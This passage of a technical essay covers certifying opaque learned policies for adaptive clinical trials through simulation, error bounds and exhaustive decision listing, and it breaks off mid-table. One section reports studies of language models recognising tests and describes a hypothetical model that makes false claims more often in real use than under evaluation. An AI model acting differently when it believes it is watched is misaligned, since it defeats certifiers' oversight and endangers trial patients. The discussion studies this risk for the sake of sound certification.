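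Checking a few points is sometimes enough. Baas and colleagues limited the false-positive rate at 21 response rates, and it stayed under control between them. Their problem has only one nuisance parameter, the response rate, and the false-positive rate changes smoothly with it. A ten-dose trial, however, has ten toxicity rates. Even if each rate is a multiple of five percentage points and the rates never fall as the dose rises, there are about 30 million possible curves.

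### Scenarios the developer has not trained on

As one remedy, the reviewer could use the simulation code submitted with the report to run scenarios the sponsor has never seen, though FDA's draft does not propose this. Because the policy can't have been trained on these scenarios, a good result is evidence of how it performs under unfamiliar conditions.

Keeping the scenarios secret creates a fairness problem, because a sponsor can't object to a scenario it doesn't know about. A reviewer could publish the plausible range and the limits in advance, keep the exact scenarios secret, and disclose them after the decision. The scenarios also become less effective as tests when a developer resubmits after each failure, because the developer learns something each time, and much more if the reviewer explains which scenario the policy failed. The reviewer should therefore replace the scenarios after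 giving detailed feedback. A reviewer who relies on the same textbooks as the developer may also overlook the same curves.

Shifted families of scenarios are easier to organise because they don't have to be kept secret. The developer changes one assumption step by step and records where the policy first breaks a limit. For Yuan's networks, the developer could simulate side effects that appear one group of patients late, then two, then three. This gives doctors a boundary they can understand, such as "reliable if side effects appear within three weeks". However, the developer can train on a published family, as happened with the exponential curve. Changing one assumption at a time also misses failures that occur only when two assumptions change together.

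A program can search for the worst scenario by proposing one, estimating the policy's error rate in it, and moving towards scenarios where the rate is higher. This method is the closest match to a worst-case limit, and it can find combinations that no reviewer would think of. The certifier has to set the range of plausible scenarios first, or the program will find absurd ones that the developer will fairly dismiss.

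In small trials the search can be exact. For two treatments with yes-or-no outcomes and a drug that does nothing, Baas and colleagues use the formula

P(x | θ) = g(x) · θ^s · (1 − θ)^(n − s)

where x is the final count of patients and successes in each group, n is the number of patients, s is the total number of successes and θ is the shared response rate. All of the policy's influence is in g(x). A computer can work this out once and then calculate the false-positive rate at any θ almost instantly, which makes the peak easy to find. The method handles trials of up to 1,000 participants.

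The formula would work even for a policy that people can't read, such as a neural network whose choices depend only on the current counts. Yuan's network takes counts and the current dose as input, and by a rough estimate a trial with four doses and 24 patients has fewer than five million possible states. A certifier could probably calculate the network's wrongful stopping rate exactly for any toxicity curve and then search for the worst curve. A trial with ten doses has far too many states for this calculation.

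Larger trials require a search by simulation, which is less conclusive. The program compares many noisy estimates and tends to pick a scenario that looks bad partly by chance, so the certifier has to simulate that scenario again with new random numbers. A search that finds no bad scenario also doesn't prove that none exists, since it may have stopped at a scenario that is worse than similar ones but not the worst overall.

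Developers should use shifted families and automated search during training, when they can still fix the faults they find. The reviewer should run a separate search on the frozen network and save the secret scenarios for last. If the network fails and the developers retrain it, the scenarios that exposed the fault become training material, and the reviewer needs new ones.

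## Running the simulations and bounding the error rate

Once the certifier has a frozen policy, a set of limits and a set of scenarios, the next job is to run trials and count errors. Suppose the limit is 2.5%, the usual one for falsely claiming that a new treatment is better. The typical distance between a simulated error rate and the true one, called the standard error, is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the true error rate and n is the number of simulated trials. At a true rate of 2.5%, the standard error is about 0.16 percentage points with 10,000 trials and 0.05 with 100,000. Ten times the computing improves the precision only about threefold.

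If the simulated error rate is exactly 2.5%, the true rate is about as likely to be above that limit as below it. The certifier should therefore compare the limit with an upper confidence bound on the error rate. A common choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the highest true error rate at which a simulation would still produce so few errors 5% of the time. This bound is below 2.5% only if the policy makes at most 224 errors in 10,000 trials (2.24%) or 2,418 in 100,000 (2.42%), so longer simulations mostly help developers whose policies have true error rates just below the limit.

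### The best of twenty networks

This bound assumes that the certifier picked the policy before seeing its results. Suppose instead that a developer trains 20 networks, each with a true error rate of 2.7%, which is above the 2.5% limit, and runs each one through 10,000 simulated trials. Any single network has about an 11% chance of appearing to meet the limit, but there is about a 91% chance that at least one of the 20 will. The lowest of the 20 simulated rates will average about 2.4%.

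Requiring the upper confidence bound to be below 2.5% reduces that chance to about 4%. With 500 networks, though, it would exceed 60%.

The remedy is to run the chosen network again with new random numbers and count only the new trials. In 100,000 of them, the network would show about 2.7% and would almost certainly fail. *BOP2-ENR* (2026), which describes a design for cancer trials that can narrow enrolment to the patients who benefit, follows this practice. It sets the design's thresholds by simulation with a safety margin, then evaluates the finished design independently and reports upper confidence limits.

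The fresh trials must be simulated after the network is frozen. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, describe an extreme case of what can otherwise happen. A developer who can read the stored test data can write a program that copies the decisions of a sound analysis on every stored dataset and claims an effect on all others. The program would pass the test with a true error rate of 100%. A milder version can occur without cheating, because repeated tuning against the same simulated trials gradually fits a network to their quirks.

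### What precise simulations leave open

Fresh trials establish the error rate only in the scenarios simulated. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) ran a million trials at each of nine values of a nuisance parameter, from 0.15 to 0.50. The highest error rate was 2.46%, against a limit of 2.5%. With a million trials the standard error is below 0.02 percentage points, so there is little doubt that the error rate is within the limit at those nine values. But the paper tested no values between 0.40 and 0.45, and it describes its guarantees as empirical rather than uniform over all scenarios without an effect.

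A sudden peak in the error rate between two neighbouring points would be surprising for a simple hand-written design, but less so for an optimized one. As Sklar warned in the talk *rigorous validation with proof by simulation*, optimization rewards designs for putting their false positives where nobody checks.

Sun and colleagues saw something like this when they had a language model repeatedly revise an AI system that decides whether a test drug delivers the same amount of active substance as a reference drug. Their original scenarios covered studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers. Four proposed revisions left the analysis unchanged at those sizes but would have raised the error rate at others. The team caught these revisions by adding random scenarios, which they drew only after freezing each revision.

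Testing random scenarios is a safeguard that takes little compute, but it can miss a small region where the policy performs badly. A certifier who wants a worst-case limit needs a bound that holds at every point in the range.

### The Tilt-Bound

James Yang, Ben Thompson and Michael Sklar provide such a statement in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*. Their method, Continuous Simulation Extension, simulates a trial at many points and then calculates how far the error rate could rise between them.

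The calculation relies on the fact that a trial's policy and final analysis use only the data, not the true response rates. If the true rates change slightly, the policy still responds to any given set of data the same way, and only the probability of each set of data changes. Those probabilities come from the outcome model, which the certifier knows.

Let F be 1 if a trial ends in a false positive and 0 if it does not. Let f(θ₀) be the error rate at a simulated point θ₀, and let w be the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the trial's data at a nearby point θ₀ + v divided by their probability at θ₀. The error rate at the nearby point is then an average over trials at θ₀, with each trial weighted by w:

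f(θ₀ + v) = E[ F · w ]

Hölder's inequality, a standard result about the average of a product, separates the two factors. Because F is only ever 0 or 1, the result simplifies to the *Tilt-Bound*:

f(θ₀ + v) ≤ f(θ₀)^(1 − 1/q) · ( E[ w^q ] )^(1/q)

The bound holds for any q of 1 or more, so a computer can search for the q that makes it smallest. The policy affects only the first factor, through its simulated error rate, while the second factor depends only on the outcome model. The bound therefore holds whether the policy is a neural network, a Bayesian calculation or even code with an undiscovered bug, as long as the certifier simulates the same code that will run the trial.

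The simplest example is a one-sided z-test, which claims a benefit when a standardised result X is above 1.96. X is normally distributed with mean θ and standard deviation 1. The drug is useless if θ is 0 and harmful if θ is negative. For this outcome model, the second factor is exp((q − 1)v²/2).

Suppose the certifier has simulated only a slightly harmful drug, with θ = −0.25, and found an error rate of 1.36%. The Tilt-Bound then gives an upper limit on the error rate for a useless drug, where v = 0.25. This limit is 12% with q = 2, 31% with q = 100, and 2.73% with the best choice, q ≈ 11.7. The true rate is 2.5%. Pinsker's inequality, an older general-purpose bound, would give 13.9%.

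The Tilt-Bound is only 0.23 points above the highest error rate that any procedure could have at 0 if its error rate at −0.25 is 1.36%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that this maximum is 2.5%, which the z-test reaches.

The Tilt-Bound can be much looser than a particular policy needs, because it covers every possible procedure. Suppose a drug does nothing, each of 200 patients has a 25% chance of responding, and a policy's error rate is 5%. The bound then allows an error rate of up to 5.4% at a response rate of 25.1%, and up to 10.7% at 26%. The two-look trial would err almost equally often at all three response rates. But the bound also has to cover a rule that announces an effect whenever an unusually large number of the 200 patients respond, and that rule's error rate would rise from about 5% to about 9% at a response rate of 26%. We can rule out this behavior in the two-look trial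 by reading its rule, but we can't rule it out in a network by reading its weights.

Adaptive policies need one more step, because the policy influences how much data each treatment receives. Yang and colleagues imagine a complete list of outcomes written before the trial, with enough entries for the largest number of patients each treatment could get. The policy reveals only some of the entries, but the result of the trial still depends only on the list, so the Tilt-Bound applies.

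### Validation and calibration

Yang and colleagues turn the bound into two procedures. *Validation* checks a finished design:

1. Divide the plausible range of the unknown parameters into small tiles, and choose a point in each, usually the centre.
2. Simulate the trial many times at each point, count the false positives and calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound.
3. Use the Tilt-Bound to extend the result to the whole tile. For the usual outcome models the highest value is always at a corner, so the computer needs to check only the corners.
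4. Compare the highest bound on any tile with the limit.

A certifier may use millions of tiles without making the confidence level stricter, because a network has to pass on every tile. If its error rate is too high on some tile, it can pass only if the simulation of that particular tile is misleadingly good, and the chance of this is at most 5% however many other tiles there are. Sun and colleagues use the same argument to avoid a correction for the number of scenarios. The earlier warning about testing 20 networks still applies, because only one of the 20 needs a lucky result for a bad network to be certified.

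*Calibration* starts from a design whose final threshold is still open, and finds a threshold that keeps the error rate under the limit:

1. Divide the range into tiles as before.
2. For each tile, run the Tilt-Bound backwards to find how low the error rate must be at the simulated point. In the z-test example, a limit of 2.5% at 0 requires a rate of at most 1.23% at −0.25.
3. Simulate the trial at that point, and rank the results by how strongly they favour the drug. With 9,999 trials and a target of 1.23%, the 122nd strongest result becomes the threshold for the tile.
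4. Use the strictest threshold found on any tile.

Using the strictest threshold is already common. *A response-adaptive multi-arm design for continuous endpoints* (2024), for example, calculates a threshold for each scenario in a finite list and uses the strictest. Continuous Simulation Extension adds a second step that extends the guarantee to the space between the scenarios.

Validation can approve a design whose error rate is slightly over the limit, with a probability the certifier chooses in advance. Calibration uses random simulations to set a threshold, and guarantees that the error rate, averaged over the thresholds it might have produced, is within the limit at every point in the range. A sponsor who runs too few simulations gets a stricter threshold and less power, which is useful to a regulator because the sponsor bears the consequences of careless work.

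Calibration also suits a learned policy because the developer can freeze the network and adjust only the final test. It requires that a stricter threshold can only remove claims of benefit. This can fail in a trial with several treatments if the threshold also applies at interim analyses, since not declaring one treatment successful may lead the trial to declare another successful later. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by adjusting the threshold only at the last analysis. A developer who calibrates 20 networks and keeps the one with the most lenient threshold can fall into the selection trap again, and should validate that network with newly simulated trials.

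### Two worked cases

Yang and colleagues validated a *basket trial*, which tests one drug in several patient groups that differ in some biological marker. There were four groups of 35 patients. The analysis used a Bayesian model that shares information between the groups, so good results in one raise the estimates for the rest. The drug was declared effective in a group if the model gave this a probability above 85%. An error meant declaring it effective in at least one group where it wasn't.

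The validation took 7.34 trillion simulated trials, which a single graphics processor completed in four hours. The error rate was well controlled when the drug worked in none of the groups, the scenario for which earlier researchers had tuned a similar design. In other parts of the range, the bound on the error rate reached 60%. One peak occurred where the drug worked very well in one group and fell just short of being useful in the other three, because the good group raised the estimates for the others above the threshold. Another occurred with two good groups and two bad ones.

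These peaks don't discredit the original design. Nobody had optimized it to control errors across the whole range, and its designers had simulated scenarios of both kinds. But they had to think of those scenarios themselves, whereas the validation found the peaks by covering the range.

The second case was a calibration on a design that an FDA official had suggested as a test. The design compares three treatments with a control in up to 800 patients. At three interim analyses, the trial may drop treatments, stop, or promote one treatment to a second stage, which has one interim and one final analysis. The four unknown response rates each ranged from 27% to 73%.

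A uniform grid at the finest spacing would have needed 281 trillion tiles. Yang and colleagues used short pilot simulations to find where the error rate was high, and put small tiles and many trials there. This reduced the total to 38.6 million tiles, with between 2,048 and 524,288 trials each. The 960 billion trials took five days on one graphics processor. The resulting rule declares success at the final analysis if the probability that the treatment beats the control is above about 93.7%. The calibration lost only about 0.16 percentage points of the 2.5% error limit to simulation uncertainty and 0.06 to the gaps between simulated points.

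The error rate again peaked at a non-obvious point, where two treatments and the control all had response rates of about 62% and the third treatment had only 27%. The third treatment's low response rate made the groups look dissimilar, so the model shared less information between them, and false positives among the other treatments became more likely.

That 27% is also the edge of the range. When Yang and colleagues made the bad treatment even worse, the error rate rose past the limit and levelled off at about 3.1%. The guarantee was correct for the stated range, but a reviewer who sees the worst case on the boundary should ask the sponsor to extend the range.

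The method also requires outcomes to come from a known family of distributions, such as Bernoulli (yes-or-no) or normal, with only the parameters unknown, so it doesn't protect against a wrong outcome model. It can handle at most about three or four unknown parameters in practice, because the number of tiles grows so fast with the number of parameters.

### The cost for a network

Yang and colleagues speculate that the method could calibrate a trial in which a neural network sets the randomisation probabilities or decides when to stop. Nothing in the mathematics prevents this, but speed is the obstacle.

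Their basket trial simulation ran about 500 million trials per second, partly because the trial is so simple. Four groups of 35 patients can produce only about 1.7 million different sets of counts, so a program can work out the decision for each set once and look it up afterwards. A network that takes 24 microseconds per choice, the speed of Strouwen and Micluṭa-Câmpeanu's motor-testing policy, needs about a millisecond for a trial with 40 choices. At that speed, 7.34 trillion trials would take about 230 years, and the four-arm calibration about 30 years. A thousand processors would reduce these to roughly 85 days and 11 days, which a large company could afford but most laboratories could not.

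With fewer unknowns, the simulations need only modest computing time. Suppose a trial has 200 patients with yes-or-no outcomes, and its only nuisance parameter is a response rate between 10% and 40%. Tiles 0.2 percentage points wide would split this range into 150 tiles. Simulating 100,000 trials per tile would mean 15 million trials in total, which would take about four hours on one processor. To prove an error rate below 5%, the certifier would need the simulated rate to stay below about 4.3% at every tile's centre, so the final test would have to be slightly stricter than usual.

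Computing time rises steeply with each additional unknown rate. With a uniform grid of the same spacing, two unknown rates would take 26 days, three would take 11 years and four would take 1,600 years. Concentrating the tiles where errors are frequent would help, as it did in the four-arm trial, but not enough to make simulation feasible for a dose-finding trial with ten unknown toxicity rates. Yuan's four-dose trial is probably small enough for exact calculation instead.

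Knowledge of how a rule behaves can replace most of this computing. Kojima, Sunami and Takeda (2026), in *Finite-Boundary Reduction and Exact Verification of Strong Familywise Error*, study trials that drop doses with too little benefit or too much toxicity. They prove that the worst case always occurs where each dose is in one of three extreme states:

- its response rate is exactly at the lowest acceptable level and it has no toxicity;
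- every patient responds and its toxicity is exactly at the highest acceptable level;
- every patient responds and it has no toxicity.

With four doses, that leaves at most 80 combinations that include an unacceptable dose, and a computer can calculate the error rate for each without simulation.

The proof needs three conditions that a designer can build into a written rule. One more response, or one fewer toxicity, must never turn a pass into a fail. Keeping more doses in the trial must never make another dose easier to drop. Each dose must also be analyzed at fixed patient numbers that don't depend on the results. A network that decides how many patients each dose receives breaks the last condition, and ordinary training doesn't enforce the first two. A developer could choose a network architecture that guarantees them, and might accept a somewhat less efficient policy in return for 80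 exact calculations.

### Interpolating the error surface

Another way to save computation is to simulate a few scenarios and estimate the rest. *Gaussian-process interpolation* fits a smooth surface to the simulated results and gives each estimate an uncertainty range, which widens with distance from the nearest simulated scenario.

Golchi (2021), in *Estimating Design Operating Characteristics in Bayesian Adaptive Clinical Trials*, applied this method to a planned trial of vitamin D against severe COVID-19. In the version Golchi studied, the outcome had four levels of severity, and each simulated trial took about two seconds. Simulating 1,000 trials in each of 800 scenarios would have taken 400 hours. Golchi simulated 80 scenarios in 40 hours and estimated the other 800 in about two minutes. The fitted surface also gave results for other decision thresholds without new simulations, which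 helps while a team is still changing the design.

The estimates were too rough for a certificate. For one strict threshold, the estimated false-positive rate at the interim analysis was 2.3%, with a 95% range from 1.3% to 3.5%. The range is this wide partly because each scenario was simulated with only 1,000 trials. When Golchi left out each simulated scenario in turn and predicted it from the others, the typical error in the probability of stopping early for benefit was 3.6 percentage points. That figure includes scenarios in which the drug works, where the probabilities are much larger. The ranges for these predictions always contained the simulated value, but the estimates were consistently too high around one size of benefit, where the distribution of results changes shape and the fitted surface didn't capture the change.

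More simulation would narrow the ranges, but they would still depend on an assumption about how quickly the error rate can change from one point to another. Golchi assumes a very smooth surface and acknowledges that this may be unrealistic in some applications. For yes-or-no outcomes, the true surface is always mathematically smooth, even if the policy's decisions are erratic, because chance variation between trials averages them out. But it can still have a peak narrower than the distance between two simulated points. In a trial with 2,000 patients, response rates of 25% and 30% produce such different data that a network could behave well at both and badly in between. Interpolating between them would miss the peak and still give a narrow uncertainty range.

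Houdouin and Saludjian (2025), in *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators*, met a similar problem when using interpolation to help certify a controller that relieves overloaded power lines. They report that grid simulators often violate the method's assumption of bell-curve behaviour, which makes the standard version inaccurate, and they propose a correction. *Adaptive Gaussian Process Search for Simulation-Based Sample Size Estimation* (2026), which uses interpolation to plan studies for medical prediction models, lists curves that rise and fall, or vary a lot, among the cases its method does not yet handle well. Both error surfaces in Yang and colleagues' study rose and fell in this way.

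Interpolation is still a good guide to which regions are likely to need small tiles and many trials. A certifier could use it in place of the pilot simulations in the four-arm calibration, then rely on the Tilt-Bound for the guarantee. If the interpolated surface is wrong, the certifier wastes some computation or gets a looser bound, but the bound remains valid.

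## What outside testing misses when the policy cannot be read

Counting errors in simulated experiments and the Tilt-Bound both work as well for a network as for a written rule, so the main number in a certificate still holds when the policy can't be read. But reviewers of a written rule also read it, which helps them in ways that counting errors can't easily replace.

### Faults too rare to count

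Suppose a network makes a dangerous choice in one experiment in a million. The chance that 100,000 simulated experiments all miss it is

(1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905,

or about 90%. If N runs produce no fault at all, the 95% upper bound p on the fault rate solves (1 − p)^N = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/N. A clean record over 100,000 runs is therefore consistent with a fault in one experiment in 33,000. Getting the bound down to one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

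A fault that rare often doesn't matter, because it changes a 5% error rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points. It does matter if one failure could kill someone, or if the policy runs very often. An automated laboratory that completes 1,000 experiments a day would encounter the fault about once every three years. Three million runs are also practical, since they take about 50 minutes for a network that needs a millisecond per trial.

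A bigger problem is that the "one in a million" figure comes from the simulator. If the simulator gives the lowest dose a toxicity rate of 1%, all three patients in the first group have a toxicity in one simulated trial in a million, so testers will almost never see how the network responds. If the true rate is 30%, this happens in one real trial in 37. Random simulation gives the least coverage of the histories that would show the simulator is wrong, which are also those where patients most need a sensible response.

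A leukaemia trial called Matchpoint had a fault of this kind in a rule that statisticians could read. Brock, Billingham and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial*, describe a Bayesian design that weighs benefit against toxicity at four doses, starting at the third. They listed its decisions in advance and checked what it would do if the first three patients all had toxicities. The design would have moved to the lowest dose, but its rules did not allow it to skip the untried second dose. It had also ruled out the second dose, because the estimated chance that this dose worked well enough was 3.7%, below the 5% threshold. So it often recommended ending the trial, although three toxicities in three patients are consistent with a true toxicity rate as low as 29%.

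The investigators expected 10% of patients to have toxicities at the starting dose. At that rate, the problem arises in one trial in a thousand, which is too rare to noticeably change any average. Brock and colleagues found it because they gave the design the history directly instead of waiting for it to arise by chance. Testers can do the same with a network.

Brock and colleagues traced the fault to two rules that interacted badly, and fixed it by lowering one threshold from 5% to 3%. A developer who found the same fault in a network would probably have to retrain it and then repeat all the tests on the new network.

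### Arguments that need a readable rule

Reviewers who can read a rule may also need to simulate fewer scenarios, because they can often see where the error rate must peak.

A dose-finding trial might treat its first nine patients at the lowest dose, where any toxicity rate up to 25% is acceptable. Suppose a written rule ends the trial if four or more patients have toxicities. The rule wrongly ends about 1% of trials if the true rate is 11%, and 17% if it is 25%. A higher true rate can only make stopping more likely, so 17% is the worst case across all acceptable rates.

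A network might stop a trial whenever exactly one of the first nine patients at the lowest dose has a toxicity. Training might not remove this quirk if few training trials treated nine patients at that dose. The network would stop 23% of trials at a true toxicity rate of 25%, but 39% at a rate of 11%. A reviewer who assumed that the error rate rises with toxicity would check high toxicity rates, where this error is less common.

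Reviewers often want more scenarios even when they can read the rule. According to *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, regulators had asked for additional simulations or scenarios in three of the five case studies of complex trial designs in a 2021 FDA progress report. When the policy cannot be read, neither side has a good argument for how many scenarios are enough.

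### What the monitoring committee has to understand

In its draft, FDA asks sponsors to discuss the planned adaptation rules in detail with the monitoring committee, to confirm the committee's "understanding and support". This is meant to prepare the committee to judge interim results while protecting patients. FDA also wants at least one committee member to be a statistician who knows the design's methods.

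Doctors already work with rules they can't follow in detail. Many dose-finding trials use the continual reassessment method (CRM), one of Yuan's benchmarks, which recommends each dose from a fitted toxicity curve. Yap, Billingham and colleagues (2015), in *Dose transition pathways*, report that trialists felt these recommendations came from a "black-box", unlike those of simple traditional rules. Yap and colleagues therefore listed what the design would recommend after each possible result in the next groups of patients. *Application of the patient-reported outcomes continual reassessment method* recommends printing such tables in the protocol so that reviewers can see how the design behaves early in the trial.

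The same tables would work for a network, and they may give doctors as much understanding as they had before. The statistician on the committee loses more. When a CRM makes an odd recommendation, the statistician can explain it by looking at the fitted curve and say whether it makes sense, but nobody on the committee can do this for a network.

It is hard to know when to overrule a policy that cannot be read. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* describes how a committee in a CRM trial may meet before each new dose and formally decide whether to accept the model's recommendation. A learned policy is worth having only if some of its choices differ from those of a conventional rule, but a committee is most likely to reject those choices and has no good way to tell which are clever and which are faulty. A committee that always defers provides little oversight,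 while rejecting whatever looks strange loses much of the network's benefit and means the trial runs a procedure that nobody simulated.

An override also affects later choices because it can produce a history that never occurred in training. Guo and colleagues' restricted source-finding policy performed poorly for this reason. A committee that makes one cautious change may therefore get worse recommendations for the rest of the trial.

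Developers can reduce the problem by building the doctors' discretion into the design. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a team that first received a decision tree with one recommended treatment in each box, and later a version that listed every treatment that met the safety criteria. A network could likewise return a list of permitted doses, and the developer could simulate doctors who always pick the lowest, always pick the highest or choose at random. The simulations would still omit interventions that nobody foresaw.

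### Policies that can recognise a test

Simulated error rates apply to real experiments only if the policy makes the same choice in a real experiment as in a simulated one with the same history. This is safe to assume for Yuan's dose-finding network because it receives only counts and a few facts about the trial. A language model that chooses experiments may also receive compound names, dates, instrument logs and notes from staff. If any of these reveals that the experiment is artificial, the model could behave differently during the test.

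In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of language models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including chats and longer tasks such as coding. Each model answered up to five questions about each record, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or was meant to measure performance. The researchers chose the questions separately for each model because questions that worked well on one could do little better than guessing on another.

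Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Random guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

Li and colleagues measured models' ability when asked. They did not test whether models notice unprompted or act on what they notice, and a model might hide its ability by answering dishonestly. They also did not study how models choose experiments. But simulated experiments may be easier to recognise than a good test conversation, since artificial data tend to lack the typing errors, gaps and interruptions of a real laboratory.

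Newer models sometimes notice, without being prompted, that they are in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, gave eight models simulated cybersecurity tasks. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated in 89% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the others in under 10%. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of a related experiment because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results.

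A model that doesn't mention the test may still have recognised it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of every model it examined differed between tests and real use. Yet the text gave no sign of this in more than 93% of the samples from each of six models.

If a policy can tell simulation from deployment, its certificate can be badly wrong. Suppose a language model makes false claims in 2% of the experiments it classifies as tests and 10% of those it classifies as real. If it classifies every simulation as a test, certifiers will measure a rate of 2% however many simulations they run. The Tilt-Bound doesn't help, because it also assumes that the policy is the same in simulation and deployment.

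Making tests more realistic is a partial remedy. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a method in which the model under test continues real conversations from their beginnings. Models then suspect a test about as often as they do in ordinary use. A certifier could do this with the records of past experiments, but only for one choice at a time, because if the model picks a different measurement from the one in the record, nobody knows what the result would have been.

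A better solution, where the task allows it, is to give the model less information that could distinguish tests from real experiments. If its only input is a table of numbers in the same format for both, it can detect a simulation only from the numbers themselves.

### Listing every decision

In a small enough trial, the certifier can list every decision the policy could make. Statisticians already do this for written rules. Norris (2020), in *What Were They Thinking?*, studied the common rule that treats patients in groups of three, with at most two groups per dose. Each group has four possible results, from no toxicities to three. The trial can take only 442 paths with four doses, and 82,954 with ten. A computer can weight the harm on each path by the path's probability and add up the results, which gives the expected harm with no simulation error. The web application *AplusB* does this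 for a whole family of such rules and counts every path, "no matter how remote".

Norris suggests that this analysis may apply to every dose-finding method based on yes-or-no toxicities. A network like Yuan's is a good test of the idea. In a trial with four doses and 24 patients in groups of three, the only inputs that vary are the counts of patients and toxicities at each dose and the dose in use. The network decides after at most seven groups, because the final formula takes over after the eighth and last.

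A dose given to k groups can have anywhere from 0 to 3k toxicities. With up to seven groups spread over four doses, there are 79,827 possible tables of counts. The current dose can be any of the four, so the network has at most 319,308 possible inputs. More than half of these can never arise, because the trial starts at the lowest dose and moves one step at a time. At 24 microseconds per choice, a computer can run the network on all 319,308 inputs in under eight seconds.

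With the list complete, the exact error rate for any given toxicity curve takes four steps:

1. Begin with the first group at the lowest dose. If the toxicity rate there is 25%, the chances of zero, one, two and three toxicities are 42.2%, 42.2%, 14.1% and 1.6%.
2. Look up the network's decision for each result.
3. Split each branch again by the possible results at the next dose, and merge branches that reach the same counts and the same current dose.
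4. When a branch ends, apply the final formula, and add up the probabilities of all the branches that end in a wrong answer.

If each toxicity rate is a multiple of five percentage points and the rates never fall as the dose rises, four doses allow 10,626 curves, so the certifier can calculate the error rate for every one. Even a fault that occurs once in a million trials appears as a row in the list. The certifier can also check every row against common-sense rules, such as that one more toxicity never leads to a higher dose.

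The list also helps with overrides. A network that always picks its top-ranked action and is never overruled can reach at most 21,844 of the inputs. For the rest, the list shows what the network would do after a committee had overruled it. The certifier can also calculate the worst error rate that a single override could cause, by assuming the override comes at the worst possible moment in each trial.

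Once the list exists, the hospital can run the trial from it without the network. This removes the risk that a different processor changes a choice. The same approach would work for a language model that receives only the counts, and the model then could not behave differently in the real trial.

Nobody is going to read 319,000 rows, so doctors would see an extract covering the first two or three groups, which can still be revealing. In Matchpoint, each patient could have a benefit, a toxicity, both or neither, which gives 20 possible results for a group of three and 400 for two groups. In one row, three patients at the third dose all had toxicities, three at the second dose then had neither benefit nor toxicity, and the design recommended going back to the third dose. For another set of results, the program recommended different doses on different runs, because it approximated a difficult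 calculation and two doses were almost tied. Brock and colleagues took this as a sign that the data could not separate the doses, and asked independent clinicians and statisticians for their views.

The list grows very fast with trial size. The table below uses Yuan's trial sizes, with one processor and 24 microseconds per choice.

| Doses | Patients | Possible inputs | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
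| 4 | 24 | 319,000 | 8 seconds |
| 6 | 36 | 378 million | 2.5 hours |
| 8 | 48 | 420 billion | 4 months |
| 10 | 60 | 450 trillion | 340 years |

A certifier could handle somewhat larger trials than this suggests by listing only the inputs that can arise when everyone follows the network's choices, but would then learn nothing about how the network behaves after an override.

The method fails for continuous measurements. A source-finding policy can measure anywhere on a surface, and each reading can take any value. Even if the certifier rounded every reading to one of 100 levels, there would be 10^18 possible histories before the tenth measurement. Listing the policy's choice after each history would take about 760,000 years, and the list would describe the policy only approximately.

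### Copies, proofs and hard limits

When a full list is impractical, the developer can train a small decision tree to imitate the network, and reviewers can read the tree instead. The tree explains the network only where the two agree. If they agree on 99% of decisions and the disagreements are spread evenly, about 7% of trials with seven decisions contain at least one disagreement. The disagreements may instead cluster in rare histories, for which the tree had few training examples.

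It is safer to deploy the tree and certify that. The network then serves only as a tool for finding a good written rule.

Formal verification is an attempt to prove that a policy never makes a certain kind of choice. This can work very well for a written rule. In *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog*, Norris and Triska (2024) wrote the common three-patient rule as a short logic program. They can use it to prove safety properties before a trial begins, and doctors can then consult the same code for advice while the trial runs.

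A program that verifies a network starts from a set of inputs, such as every history with two or more toxicities in the latest group. It calculates the range of values each layer could produce and passes these ranges to the next layer. If the final ranges rule out a dose increase, this proves that the network won't increase the dose for any history in the set, including those no simulation would produce. The method also works for continuous measurements.

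The ranges tend to become too wide. If two signals in a network both equal some number a between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a program that tracks each signal separately can establish only that the difference lies between −1 and 1. This imprecision builds up from layer to layer, so a proof often fails for a network that has no fault. More careful methods give narrower ranges but take much longer. A proof about single choices also doesn't bound the error rate of a whole trial. To bound that, the certifier still needs a model of the outcomes.

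Hard limits enforced outside the policy work without anyone having to understand it. In the 24-patient trial, separate software could end the trial once nine patients have had toxicities. At most eight patients can have had them when the last group begins, and that group can add at most three. No trial can therefore exceed 11 toxicities, whatever the network does and however wrong the simulator is.

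Adding such a limit to Yuan's network would stop about 6% of trials early even if every patient received a dose with a toxicity rate of exactly 25%, one of Yuan's targets. The developer would also have to simulate the network and the limit together.

The limit also holds only if results are reported promptly. If the results of two earlier groups are always pending when a new group starts, the maximum rises from 11 toxicities to 17.

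## Keeping approval valid when the world or the policy changes

*Drift* is a change, after approval, in the process under study or in the policy, such as when a hospital changes its routine care or a developer retrains the network. Drift can make a simulated error rate wrong, because that rate depends on both the process and the policy. A cap on toxicities keeps working because it doesn't depend on either. Unlike a certificate based on a simulator that was wrong from the start, one invalidated by drift may have been sound when the regulator accepted it.

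### When response rates move during a trial

A limit on false positives may hold only if the control response rate stays the same throughout the trial. Some adaptive designs depend heavily on this condition, which is easy to overlook. One example is response-adaptive randomisation, which gives new patients a higher chance of receiving whichever treatment has done better so far. In its draft, FDA calls time trends perhaps the most concerning problem with this method.

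Suppose two treatments work equally well. In the first period of a trial, 30% of patients respond to either one. Routine care then improves, and in the second period 50% respond. The trial splits its first 100 patients equally. The new treatment happens to be slightly ahead, so the policy gives it 75 of the next 100. If each group responds at exactly its true rate, the results are:

| | Control | New treatment |
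|---|---|---|
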